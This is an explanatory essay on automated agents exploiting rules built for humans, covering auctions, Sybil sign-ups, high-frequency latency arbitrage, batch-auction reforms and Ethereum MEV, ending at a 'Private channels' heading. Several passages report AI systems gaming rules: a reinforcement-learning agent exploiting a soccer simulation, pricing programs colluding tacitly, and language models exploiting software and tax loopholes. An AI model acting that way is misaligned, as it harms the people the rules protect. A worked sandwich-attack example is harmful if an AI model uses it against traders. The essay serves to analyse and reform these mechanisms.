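# What happens when automated agents play games designed for human participants

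## What rules take for granted about the people who use them

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into an outcome. In an auction, people submit bids, and the rules determine who gets the item and at what price. Stock exchanges, elections, prize competitions, ticket sales and appointment systems are mechanisms too. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose such rules, dates from the 1970s.

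Designers wrote the rules of most of these games for people and relied, often without noticing, on people being unable or unwilling to do certain things. Automated agents, which are programs that choose their own actions, now play many of these games, and a program may lack the limit that made a rule work.

### Two auctions with three bidders

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo want the same painting, which is worth 90 to Ana, 60 to Ben and 30 to Cleo. Each knows their own value, but knows only that each of the other two values is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 120.

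In a first-price sealed auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Ana would gain nothing by winning at 90, so she has to bid lower. Her strategy is her complete plan for acting in the mechanism, such as "bid two-thirds of what the painting is worth to me". An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In this auction, it is an equilibrium for everyone to bid two-thirds of their value. If Ben and Cleo follow that plan, their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 80, so a bid of b from Ana beats both of them with probability (b/80)². Her expected gain is (90 − b) × (b/80)², which is largest at b = 60. The three bids are then 60, 40 and 20, and Ana wins and pays 60.

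All this depends on Ana guessing well what the others will bid. If she wrongly believes that nobody else would go above 30, she bids 31, and Ben wins the painting with his bid of 40, although he values it less than she does. In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, the economist Hal Varian (1995) used a mistake of this sort to introduce the alternative he recommended, the second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction. The highest bid still wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid.

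Here Ana should bid 90. If the highest rival bid is below 90, she wants to win, and a bid of 90 wins. She pays the rival's bid whatever her own winning bid was, so bidding less than 90 saves nothing and risks losing. If the highest rival bid is above 90, she wants to lose, and a bid of 90 loses. Ana needs no beliefs about Ben or Cleo to work this out. When everyone bids truthfully, Ana wins and pays Ben's 60, so the seller receives the same sum as before.

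A mechanism is strategy-proof when no participant can gain by misreporting what they want. The second-price auction has this property, unlike the first-price auction. In a first-price auction, a program with records of Ben's past bids could do better than Ana. In a second-price auction, the program's best bid is its owner's true value, and Ana can bid her own true value without a program's help.

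The proof covers only the strategies in the model, though, while participants can use any strategy the rules permit, including ones the designer never thought of. In 1993 the Australian government auctioned licences for satellite television under rules that let one bidder enter several bids and abandon the high ones. A company named Ucom won one of the licences with a bid of A$212 million. As Varian recounts, Ucom then defaulted, and the licence passed to the second-highest bidder, which was also Ucom. After several more defaults, the company paid A$117 million.

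Ucom's managers found a loophole without using a computer. A loophole is an action that the rules permit and reward but that defeats the designer's purpose. The security writer Bruce Schneier defines a "hack" similarly in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), which treats the tax code as hackable in the same way as software.

### Three kinds of automated agent

A fixed program follows instructions a person wrote in advance. It finds nothing new, but it acts in thousandths of a second and does the same thing every time. Varian (2023), in *AI and mechanism design*, notes that tiredness never makes such systems press the wrong button.

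In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to meet a numerical goal. It can play more rounds than any person could in a lifetime, many of them against copies of itself, and arrive at strategies that nobody wrote down. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, describes a simulated soccer game in which the program learned to kick the ball out of bounds, which forced the goalkeeper to throw it in and leave the goal undefended. Learned behaviour can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Varian retells a story about a military sensor, trained to detect approaching soldiers, that missed all eight of the Marines who tested it. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres and another wore the branches of a fir tree.

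A language model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. The model reads the situation as text, so nobody has to turn the mechanism into numbers first. The agent can read the rulebook, the web form and its owner's wishes, and negotiate with hundreds of counterparties at once, all in ordinary language. In 2023 Varian thought that such models mostly retrieve existing answers, and that only programs trained by self-play find new strategies. That division has not lasted. By May 2026, The Guardian's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), an essay about a model from the AI company Anthropic, described a deluge of software flaws that these models find and exploit.

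### Six limits and a sign-up sheet

Suppose a club offers 100 free places on a course through an online sign-up sheet that opens at 9:00, first come, first served, with one place per name. Three hundred people want a place, and each needs at least about ten seconds to fill in the form. The sheet fills within minutes, mostly with people who cared enough to be at their screens at nine. Now suppose one of the 300 uses a program to sign up.

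**Reaction time.** The program submits the form a fraction of a second after nine and always gets in. That leaves 99 places for the other 299 people, whose chances fall from 33.3% to 33.1%. Speed alone does almost no harm here when only one entrant has it and enters under one name. It does far more harm where the fastest participant takes the whole prize, or where the race restarts every second.

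**Attention.** People check the sheet at nine and then go about their day. The program keeps checking, so it gets any place that someone cancels at three in the afternoon. It can also watch the sheets of every other club in the country. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic survey of AI agents in markets, that an agent can search exhaustively where a person has to sample.

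**Effort.** Somebody who only half wants the course will not get up early to sign the sheet. That small nuisance sorts the keen from the indifferent, although no rule mentions it. For a program the nuisance is close to zero, so its owner can sign up for every course on offer and decide later, which leaves some chairs empty. Shahidi and colleagues make the general point that agents are limited by computing power, whereas people are limited by time. They picture agents that start negotiating in January 2026 over holiday rentals for the summer of 2027. They also expect easily produced, customised job applications to flood employers, who then find it harder to pick the right candidate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup 3*, uses the phrase "the difficulty is load-bearing" to describe this reliance on effort in many parts of society.

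**Search for strategies.** Designers have long relied on people not noticing flaws in their rules. Suppose an online form for claiming free places is meant to open at nine, but the server accepts entries sent directly to it before then, and anyone who gets a place can later change the name on it. One or two people might notice either flaw. A program that tries every request the server will accept can find both quickly, and its operator can use the second to sell the places. For some voting rules, designers have also relied on the amount of computation a voter would need to work out how to gain by misreporting their preferences.

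**Rules can assume that colluding requires communication.** Say two resellers now hold places and want to keep the resale price high. If they are people, they have to agree on it, which takes conversation and some trust and tends to leave evidence. Two pricing programs that observe each other's prices might settle at a high price without exchanging a message. Economists use the term tacit collusion for prices held above the competitive level without agreement or communication between rivals. A rule that forbids agreements does not obviously cover this.

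**One identity per person.** The sheet allows one place per name, and most people have only one name they are willing to use. A program can enter a hundred names and fill the sheet before the first person has finished the form, which leaves no places for the other 299 people. With one name, it could take only one place, however fast it was. Using extra names in this way is called false-name participation, or a Sybil attack.

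The limits also interact when the club tries to fix its rules. If it replaces the race with a lottery, the program's speed no longer helps. But with 299 people and 100 invented names in the draw, the program would still win about 25 of the 100 places on average. To reduce that number, the club has to check who is behind each name.

A simulation in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows that when participants are software, a rule such as "one place each" is incomplete until someone decides what counts as one participant. Gurney and Morstatter argue that familiar economic institutions suit participants who have private minds, learn their skills and each persist as one person. A program's skill, by contrast, can be copied in moments. In the simulation, 16 providers and 16 exact copies of their planning software carried out 64 route-planning tasks for eight customers. One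 set of rules treated each copy as a new supplier, which made 40 economic participants. Another treated the copies as licensed equipment, which made 24. A third treated them as successors that shared duties with their originals. Every task ran identically under all three sets of rules, which changed only who counted as a participant, who owed the work and who got the money. The simulation does not show how the rules affect incentives, because none of its agents tried to gain from the differences.

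People and programs also differ in ways the six limits don't cover. Varian adds that software does not fear destruction, because its owner can always build a replacement, so a threat to "blow us both up" is more believable from a machine than from a person. Many rules also rely on shame, reputation and the prospect of punishment.

### Rational machines and fast loopholes

Varian suggested in 1995 that game theory, which critics fault for its "hyper-rational" picture of people, might suit software well. Parkes and Wellman (2015) developed this idea into a research programme in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*. They describe AI as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which they call *machina economicus*. They argue that if this attempt comes close to succeeding, theories of how to design good rules may be more relevant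 to machines than they have been to people, and an economy of AIs may run on rules quite different from the ones people use.

Parkes gave an example in an interview, Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*. Advertisers on search engines state their budgets and goals, and the system works out their bids. This applies the revelation principle, a theorem that Varian also relies on. Under this principle, if a mechanism can achieve a result when participants play strategically, another mechanism can achieve it by asking them for the truth and making truth their best answer. Researchers had by then effectively solved one restricted, two-player version of poker, after decades of work. But Parkes expected perfect rationality to remain out of reach in most complex settings, so machines may need their own economic theory.

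Computing power does not protect an agent from a badly chosen strategy. Varian imagines a selling program that accepts any offer above its owner's secret minimum. By starting at zero and raising the offer a little at a time, a buyer can get the item for barely more than the minimum.

Schneier argues that complex rules always contain mistakes, and that finding the profitable ones has until now taken expertise, time, creativity and luck. In his Belfer Center report, he predicts that AI will change the speed, scale and scope of the search, while the institutions that close loopholes keep working at a human pace. His best evidence is for the slowness of institutions. The US tax law of 2017 raised the tax on children's unearned income, which by an oversight included the survivor benefits of military families, and some families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed that this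 was an error, but Congress didn't repeal the provision until December 2019. (Schneier wrongly describes it as unrepealed in 2021.) The tax authority can act quickly when a ruling is enough. It blocked most attempts to prepay the following year's property tax within days of the law's passage, but nobody has a procedure for closing a thousand new loopholes at once.

For the first half, the evidence in 2021 was thin, consisting of simulated games and schemes devised by people. Schneier conceded that an AI needs formal rules, a goal and feedback before it can begin. By that reasoning, finance would come first, and the ambiguity of most human rules would protect them for a while. (The report also says that loosely worded norms offer more loopholes than rigid rules, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Language models have weakened that protection because they can read statutes as prose. The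 prediction has come true in software. For other systems of rules, The Guardian essay still placed the deluge in the near future, while *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), adapted from Schneier's August 2026 keynote, says AI systems are already learning to exploit loopholes in tax law.

Schneier does not expect the attackers to win in the end, because a legislature can run the same tools on a bill before passing it. The danger lies in the transition, when attackers can use the tools on old rules that nobody tested this way.

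### The case that agents will make rules work better

Human limits also keep some of the best rules that economists know from being widely used, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make these rules practical. Their main example is deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching, say, workers to jobs. Workers apply to their first choice; each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. In the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got, and the procedure is strategy-proof for the side that applies. But everyone has to rank their options, and few people will rank a thousand employers. Online platforms mostly rely instead on recommendations that show everybody the same popular choices. An agent that can turn a paragraph about someone's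 tastes into a full ranking would spare people that work, if language model agents do report what their owners want.

Other gains need no new mechanism. Some firms profit from customers who choose the wrong phone contract, and a competent agent would choose the right one. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave, but if both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every permissible question, the question reveals nothing about the applicant. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry about agents that transact too fast and in too great numbers for people to oversee, but they still propose auctions among agents as a fair way to divide resources.

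These hopes conflict with Schneier's fears less than they seem to. Schneier is mostly writing about existing rules that depend on human limits, while the optimists are mostly writing about new rules that someone would design. The optimists' case is weakest where it relies on the owner's instructions to the agent. A home seller can easily tell an agent that they want a high price and a quick sale. But a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things, and Shahidi and colleagues warn that with so many dimensions, small errors in reporting can propagate. Strategy-proofness guarantees that a true report is the best one to make, but the mechanism will still act on a mistaken one.

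## Reaction time: high-frequency trading on stock exchanges

The program that raced for a place on the club's course did little harm, because it could take only one place in 100. Speed is worth far more on a stock exchange. The first order to arrive can take everything on offer at a good price, and a new race starts whenever news moves the price.

Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a given number of shares at a given price or better. The exchange keeps it in a list, called the book, until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it. When a new order arrives that matches one already in the book, the exchange makes the trade immediately, at the older order's price. If several orders in the book match, the one with the best price trades first, and if their prices are equal, the oldest trades first.

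Some firms make money by keeping two orders in the book, an offer to buy at slightly less than they think the share is worth and an offer to sell at slightly more. Economists call such a firm a liquidity provider. Its two prices are its quote, and the gap between them is the spread. An investor who wants to trade immediately pays half the spread to avoid waiting for another investor.

The exchange's computer handles all messages about a share, including cancellations, one at a time in order of arrival, which is called serial processing. Trading floors used versions of the same rule, but nobody there could tell which of two shouts came first if they were a thousandth of a second apart. A computer can distinguish messages that close together, and it always puts one first.

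### One race

Suppose a share is worth £100, and a trading firm offers to sell one at £100.09 and to buy one at £99.91. Public news then raises the value to £101. Five trading firms, including the one that made these offers, see the news at the same instant and have equally fast equipment.

The owner sends a message to cancel the offer at £100.09, so that it can post a higher one. The other four firms each send an order to buy at £100.09. They usually mark these orders "immediate or cancel", which means the exchange must fill them at once or drop them. All five messages arrive at almost the same moment, and the exchange has to process one of them first. If it processes the cancellation first, the other four firms get nothing. If it processes one of the purchases first, that buyer gets a £101 share for £100.09, the owner loses 91p, and the exchange replies to the owner that it is too late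 to cancel.

If five equally fast firms, including the price's owner, race to reach an out-of-date price, the owner loses four times out of five. With N firms, it loses with probability (N − 1)/N. Traders use the word "sniping" for profiting from an out-of-date price before its owner can change it, and economists call it "latency arbitrage".

Nobody in this example had private information. In the usual economic theory, a trader needs private information to beat the market, and prices absorb public news at no cost. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the profit to the exchange's rules. When an exchange treats time as continuous and processes messages one at a time, one trader is always first and can profit even from public news.

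### What investors pay

The liquidity provider expects to lose these races, so it sets its spread wide enough to cover the losses. In the model, as Budish (2023) set it out in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, the spread s settles where

λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2).

The left side is the rate at which investors arrive times the half-spread each one pays. The right side is the rate at which the share's value jumps times the expected gain from trading against the out-of-date quote. J is the size of the jump. A jump smaller than half the spread doesn't start a race, because trading at the old price would not be profitable.

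Suppose 10 investors arrive each minute, each wanting to buy or sell one share, and the value jumps by £1, up or down, once a minute. If h is the half-spread, the condition becomes 10h = 1 − h, so h = 1/11, or about 9p, which gives the £100.09 in the example.

The right-hand side counts the whole gain, even though the owner loses only four races in five, because a liquidity provider could give up quoting and become a sniper. In the example, the provider collects 91p a minute from investors and loses 73p on average to snipers, which leaves 18p. Each sniper wins one race in five, so it also makes 18p, a fifth of 91p. At any narrower spread, sniping would pay better than quoting.

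Firms keep joining the race until the cost of competing uses up this profit. If staying competitive costs 18p a minute, the market supports five firms, and the 91p that investors pay goes on cables, hardware and engineers. The spread does not depend on how fast the firms are. If all five double their speed, investors pay the same and each firm's costs rise, but a firm that refuses to upgrade will lose every race. All five would be better off if they could agree not to invest, but each would then want to break the agreement.

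The race also makes the market thinner. A provider that offers 1,000 shares at an outdated price loses money on all 1,000, but few investors want that many. Providers therefore offer fewer shares, which makes large trades more expensive.

The model includes no reason for a spread other than sniping, so without snipers its spread would be zero. In a real market, liquidity providers would still need a spread to cover their losses to better-informed traders.

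### Two versions of the S&P 500

In an early version of their paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) looked at two securities that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. Over an hour or even a minute, their prices move together almost perfectly. But in 2011, the correlation between their movements was only about 0.1 over 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and about 0.01 over one millisecond. Each security has its own order book, and nothing makes the two books change at the same instant.

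When the Chicago price jumps, New York quotes are out of date for a few milliseconds. Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand chances a day to trade on outdated quotes for this one pair, worth roughly $75 million a year. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between the two cities, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete.

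If the model is right, this spending should shorten the opportunities without making them less profitable, and that is what happened. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit per unit stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility.

However, these calculations used price records from only one pair of securities, which is a weak basis for estimating the cost of all such races. They showed that money was available, but not who raced for it.

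### Finding the losers

Ordinary market data cannot show that a race took place. In the five-firm example, the data would contain a purchase at £100.09 followed by some new quotes, just as they would if one investor had happened to buy a share shortly before the news. The evidence of a race is the three orders to buy that arrived too late and the cancellation that failed. These messages did not change the order book, so they do not appear in data about it.

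Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain these messages from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, analysed about 2.2 billion of them, covering the 350 largest British listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted an event as a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

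The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest, had 537 races a day in its shares, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average FTSE 100 share's trading day and accounted for 22% of its trading volume. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but random delays inside the exchange's system put the winner's ahead.

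Six firms won 82% of the races and also made up most of the losers, as the model predicts when competitors are about equally fast. Four of them were mainly snipers, taking 57% of the shares that changed hands in races and supplying only 11%. Firms outside the six supplied 58% and tried to cancel in only about 8% of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35% for the top six. By the time a slower firm works out that its price is wrong, it has probably already received notice of the sale. A language model agent that left offers in the order book would be in the same position, since it cannot read a headline in 200 microseconds.

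An average race was worth only about £2, measured against the market price ten seconds later, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money after one second. But there were 71,000 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues divided the total profit by the value of all trading outside races and got 0.53 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), or about 5p for someone buying £1,000 of shares. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points to trade immediately, so the races accounted for about 17% of that cost.

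The 17% is what investors would save if sniping disappeared and liquidity providers passed on the whole benefit. It excludes any costs the replacement rules might bring. Aquilina and colleagues put the profits at about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure is much less certain because it rests on nine weeks of data from one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, which trade in similar order books.

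### Do fast traders earn their keep?

Much of the research on automated trading is favourable. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites studies in which algorithms narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. High-frequency firms also tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which helps to correct prices. Their record in a crisis is worse. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, high-frequency traders did not start the fall but amplified it. (Exchanges mostly treat that problem with trading halts.)

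Budish and colleagues accept that computers made trading cheaper. They argue that spreads are still wider than they need to be, though narrower than in the 1990s. Most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when electronic trading was replacing the trading floor, which is a different change from cutting a few more microseconds off reaction times.

The argument about correcting prices is weak for sniping in particular. In the example, the owner had already sent a message to change its price when the sniper bought the share. The sniper therefore brought the market to £101 at most a few microseconds sooner, which matters little when a company reports its earnings only about once every three months.

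The London data also let Aquilina and colleagues separate quoting prices from racing, which are both called high-frequency trading. After allowing for the price movements that followed their trades, liquidity providers made about 0.24 basis points outside races and lost 1.83 in them. Even the fastest firms lost money in races when they had a quote in the book, so speed protected them only in part. A reform that stopped the races would leave the profitable, useful business of quoting prices in place.

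### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed dividing the trading day into short intervals, each one second long in their 2013 version and a tenth of a second long in their 2015 version. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive within an interval without showing them to anyone. At the end it would find the single price at which the quantity people want to buy equals the quantity others want to sell, and make all the trades at that price. If too many orders compete at that price, each would get a share in proportion to its size, so arriving early within the interval would bring no advantage.

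In the same race under these rules, with intervals of a tenth of a second, news raises the share's value to £101 halfway through an interval. The owner of the offer at £100.09 now has 50 milliseconds to withdraw it, which is plenty. Even if it fails to, the snipers gain nothing, because they have to compete on price. Four of them want one share that is worth £101, and a firm that bids £100.50 will lose to one that bids £100.60. Competition raises the bids to £101, and the owner sells at the correct price.

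A speed advantage still matters when news arrives at the very end of an interval. A firm that reacts a millisecond faster than everyone else can act alone on news from the last millisecond. That is a hundredth of the interval, so the advantage is worth about a hundredth of what it was in a continuous market. If two firms are that fast, they have to bid against each other.

The drawbacks of batch auctions come from making traders wait. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) models each trading system as a kind of queue. In a continuous market, a trader in a hurry can pay the spread to trade immediately. In a batch auction, traders wait half an interval on average, however urgent their trades, and some may not trade at all when one side of the market is larger than the other. Continuous trading performs better, by 52% in one simulation, when traders arrive at a moderate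 rate and the differences between their valuations are limited.

That result doesn't carry over easily to the auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed. The loss from waiting is proportional to the interval between auctions, and with intervals of a tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which few investors would notice. Aldridge's model does show why the interval shouldn't be much longer, and why shortening it is the natural remedy for losses from waiting.

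Batch auctions also leave gaps in price information, because no trades take place while a batch fills. Taiwan offers the best evidence on how much this matters, because its stock exchange used batch auctions for years and switched to continuous trading in 2020. According to Aldridge, liquidity and price accuracy improved for small and medium-sized companies, while the largest saw only a marginal gain in accuracy. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Taiwan had held auctions every 5 seconds since 2014, down from every 25 seconds. The 5-second interval was still fifty times as long as the one Budish and colleagues suggested in 2015, so the results are stronger evidence against slow auctions than against fast ones.

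### Uniform delays

A simpler idea is to delay every incoming message by the same amount. The American exchange IEX, for example, delays orders by 350 microseconds. On its own, this doesn't change the outcome of the five-firm race, because the owner's cancellation and the snipers' purchases are all delayed equally and stay in the same order.

The delay protects orders that the exchange itself keeps up to date. An investor can have IEX peg an order, which means keeping it level with the prices on other exchanges. IEX's computer receives those prices without the delay, so when they move, it can adjust the order before any sniper's message gets through. The added wait is negligible, but a liquidity provider that sets its own prices doesn't get this protection.

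An exchange could help that provider by delaying purchases and sales but letting cancellations through at once. The provider would then win nearly every race. It could also use its head start to withdraw an offer when it saw a large investor buying the same share elsewhere, which would make the quotes investors see less dependable.

### Who would change the rules

Exchanges make money from the race by renting out space beside their own computers, known as co-location, and selling direct data feeds to firms that need to see prices without delay. In the worked example, the 91p a minute that investors pay ends up being spent on speed, and some of it goes to exchanges. Batch auctions would make an exchange's fastest products nearly worthless. An exchange that switched alone would lose this revenue and might not attract enough new business to replace it, and its rivals could copy the design if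 it worked. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the winning firms and others who profit from the race have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

A reform at one exchange would not end the races. The same American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, according to Aquilina and colleagues' count in 2021, and a price change on one can start a race on all the others. Between 2016 and 2019, several exchanges, including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange, followed IEX by proposing their own delays. Regulators in different countries investigated high-frequency trading but did not agree on what to do about it.

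Batch auctions have spread furthest in Europe, where they run alongside continuous trading in the same shares. In an April 2026 call for evidence, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), reported that frequent batch auctions had grown from 3.1% of share trading in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025, while continuous trading in visible order books had fallen from 54.4% to 44.6%.

ESMA's advisory Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group (2026), in *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Call for Evidence*, thought that a wish to escape the fastest traders could partly explain the growth of batch auctions. European batch auctions last for a random length of time, which removes the advantage of speed. But the group cautioned that some of the shift after 2022 may simply reflect calmer markets. Markets were unusually volatile that year, and traders prefer the certainty of continuous trading when prices are swinging.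 A new EU cap on trading in "dark" venues, which hide orders until they have traded, is a less likely cause, because batch auctions grew at a similar pace in Britain, which had dropped its cap.

These European auctions also do less to end the speed races than the ones Budish and colleagues proposed. Aldridge reports that when ESMA reviewed them in 2019, 99.9% of the orders took their price from a reference set elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Investors who use these auctions avoid the snipers, but the price still comes from an order book where traders race.

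## Transaction order: bots that profit from the sequence of blockchain trades

Whoever assembles the next batch of trades on a blockchain chooses their order, and traders can pay for a better place. Stock exchanges instead carry out trades in the order messages arrive.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central operator. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Before a transaction is added to a block, it normally waits in a public pool called the mempool, where anyone can read it. The ledger also stores programs, called smart contracts, that run when a transaction calls them. Some of them are exchanges.

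Running a program takes computation, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. The sender pays a fee equal to the gas used times the price they offer per unit. Until September 2022, computers called miners made the blocks and collected the fees. Since then, the network has picked a validator at random to make each block, and validators must put up a deposit to be eligible.

The maker of a block may put transactions in any order, and the obvious choice is to put those with the highest gas price first. This rule treats everyone alike and lets people in a hurry pay to go ahead. Under the same rule, a bot can read a pending trade, calculate its effect on prices, and pay a slightly higher gas price to trade first. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.

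Blockchains group trades into blocks, but the trades within a block still happen one after another, each at its own price, so going first remains an advantage. A batch auction would remove that advantage.

### A bidding war over a typing error

In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, apparently by mistake. A bot could buy tokens from another user's sell offer and sell them to this buyer in a single transaction. A smart contract made this safe by cancelling both trades if either failed. The opportunity was worth 0.79 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), or about $267.

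*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) recorded the contest that followed. Two bots submitted the same trade and kept replacing it with versions that offered a higher gas price. The bidding opened at 25 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of gas, and after five seconds one bot had reached 134.02. That bid won, and the bot's owner paid a fee of 0.015 ETH, about $5. The miner also included the rival's bid of 133.76, which failed but still cost its owner about 0.004 ETH. Meanwhile the bots kept bidding, and sent 85 bids in all in under 14 seconds. The highest was 8,856 gwei, a price at which the winning trade would have cost more than it brought in.

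The ledger doesn't record replaced bids, so Daian and colleagues ran their own computers on the network for nine months to collect them. They found revenue of more than $6 million by early 2019, but they counted only trades that made a profit in every token involved, on a few exchanges, so the true total was certainly higher. Some of the revenue came from ordinary users' mistakes, and several people left public comments begging a bot to return their money.

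Most of these opportunities attracted only one bot. Where bots competed, many made almost nothing, but winners on average kept most of the revenue. This is surprising because two bots that both value a prize at 1 ETH should each bid almost that much for it. In a sealed auction they would, and the miner would get nearly the whole prize.

Daian and colleagues attribute the difference to the timing of blocks. In 2019 blocks arrived at random, about 15 seconds apart on average, and whichever bot was ahead when a block arrived won. The most common network software also required a bot to raise its own bid by at least 12.5%. If two bots take turns making the smallest raise allowed, each has a chance of being ahead when the block arrives, while the price is still low. If one jumps ahead out of turn, the other immediately bids the whole value of the prize, which leaves no profit for either.

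With turns of 0.4 seconds and network delays of 0.1 seconds, as measured on Ethereum, neither bot can gain by breaking this pattern, so it is an equilibrium. The bots' usual raises did settle near 12.5% over time. Daian and colleagues claim only that the bots' behaviour moved towards the strategy in the model, not that the bots followed it exactly. They also cannot rule out that some bots avoided bidding wars by privately dividing up the opportunities.

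### When rewriting the ledger pays

In one block, a bot made about 100 ETH from an error in an exchange's pricing formula. The miner's standard reward for that block was 3 ETH, and the ordinary fees were 0.022 ETH. Another miner could have earned far more by making a rival version of that block, with the profitable trade in its own name, than by adding the next block. If miners compete to replace old blocks, nobody can be sure that a completed payment won't be reversed.

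Daian and colleagues also calculated the profit from rewriting a whole day of blockchain history. Suppose a token rises from $1 to $3 after a day in which people traded $1 million of it. An attacker who could redo that day's blocks could take the buying side of every trade and gain $2 million. Renting enough computing power to do so would have cost an estimated $1.78 million in March 2019.

This attack was only a calculation, and Daian and colleagues found no sign that miners were colluding with bots. Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022, so nobody can now attack it by renting mining hardware. Validators took over the power to choose the order of trades.

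### A sandwich attack

On many blockchain exchanges, a smart contract takes the place of an order book. It holds a pool of two tokens and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. In a constant-product pool, each trade must leave the product of the two token amounts unchanged.

For example, a pool might hold 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth one dollar, and charge no fees. The product of the two amounts is 2 billion, and the starting price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. If a trader adds 20,000 USDC, the pool has 2,020,000 USDC and must hold 990.10 ETH to keep the product at 2 billion. The trader receives the other 9.90 ETH.

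A bot that sees this trade in the mempool can carry out a sandwich attack. It buys ETH just before the trade, which raises the price, and sells just after it.

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker buys with 100,000 USDC | 2,100,000 | 952.38 | 47.62 ETH |
| Victim buys with 20,000 USDC | 2,120,000 | 943.40 | 8.98 ETH |
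| Attacker sells 47.62 ETH | 2,018,132 | 991.02 | 101,868 USDC |

The victim gets 8.98 ETH instead of 9.90, and the attacker gains about 1,870 USDC. The attacker takes almost no risk if it controls the order of the trades. It can do this by offering a slightly higher gas price than the victim for its purchase and a slightly lower one for its sale.

The victim's main defence is a slippage limit, which cancels the trade if it would bring in less than a stated amount. With a limit of 0.5%, the victim must receive at least 9.85 ETH. The attacker can then spend only about 5,000 USDC before the victim's trade, because a larger purchase would cause that trade to be cancelled. The attacker's gain falls to about 100 USDC, or 0.5% of the victim's trade. If the pool charged 0.3% per trade, fees would take about 30 USDC of that.

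A tighter limit gives more protection but also makes the trade fail more often when prices move for ordinary reasons. A loose limit can lead to very large losses. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a trader who tried in March 2025 to swap 220,000 USDC for USDT, another dollar token, and received about 5,000. Even a 10% limit would have stopped the trade.

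Estimates of how often sandwich attacks happen on Ethereum vary with the detection method. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) estimates an average of more than one every two blocks. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025), which requires the same sender to make both of the attacker's trades, confirms about 120,000 attacks in November and December 2024, or roughly one every four blocks.

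### Trades that correct prices

Some extraction is useful because it brings a pool's price back in line with other exchanges. A pool receives no price data from those exchanges, and its own price changes only when somebody trades with it. After the 20,000 USDC purchase without a sandwich, the pool's price is about 2,040 USDC per ETH. If ETH still costs 2,000 elsewhere, a bot can buy 9.90 ETH there for about 19,800 USDC and sell it to the pool for 20,000. The bot makes about 200 USDC, and the pool's price returns to 2,000, so the next buyer doesn't overpay.

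The first trader loses nothing, because the bot acts after the purchase. When the outside price moves first, the bot instead profits at the expense of the people who own the tokens in the pool, much as snipers on a stock exchange profit from out-of-date quotes. Bots also close out loans when the borrower's collateral no longer covers the debt, which protects lenders.

A good fix would therefore stop bots from trading ahead of users but still let the bots trade after them. Most of the fixes below try to do this by controlling who can see a pending trade or by selling the right to act on it.

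### Private channels

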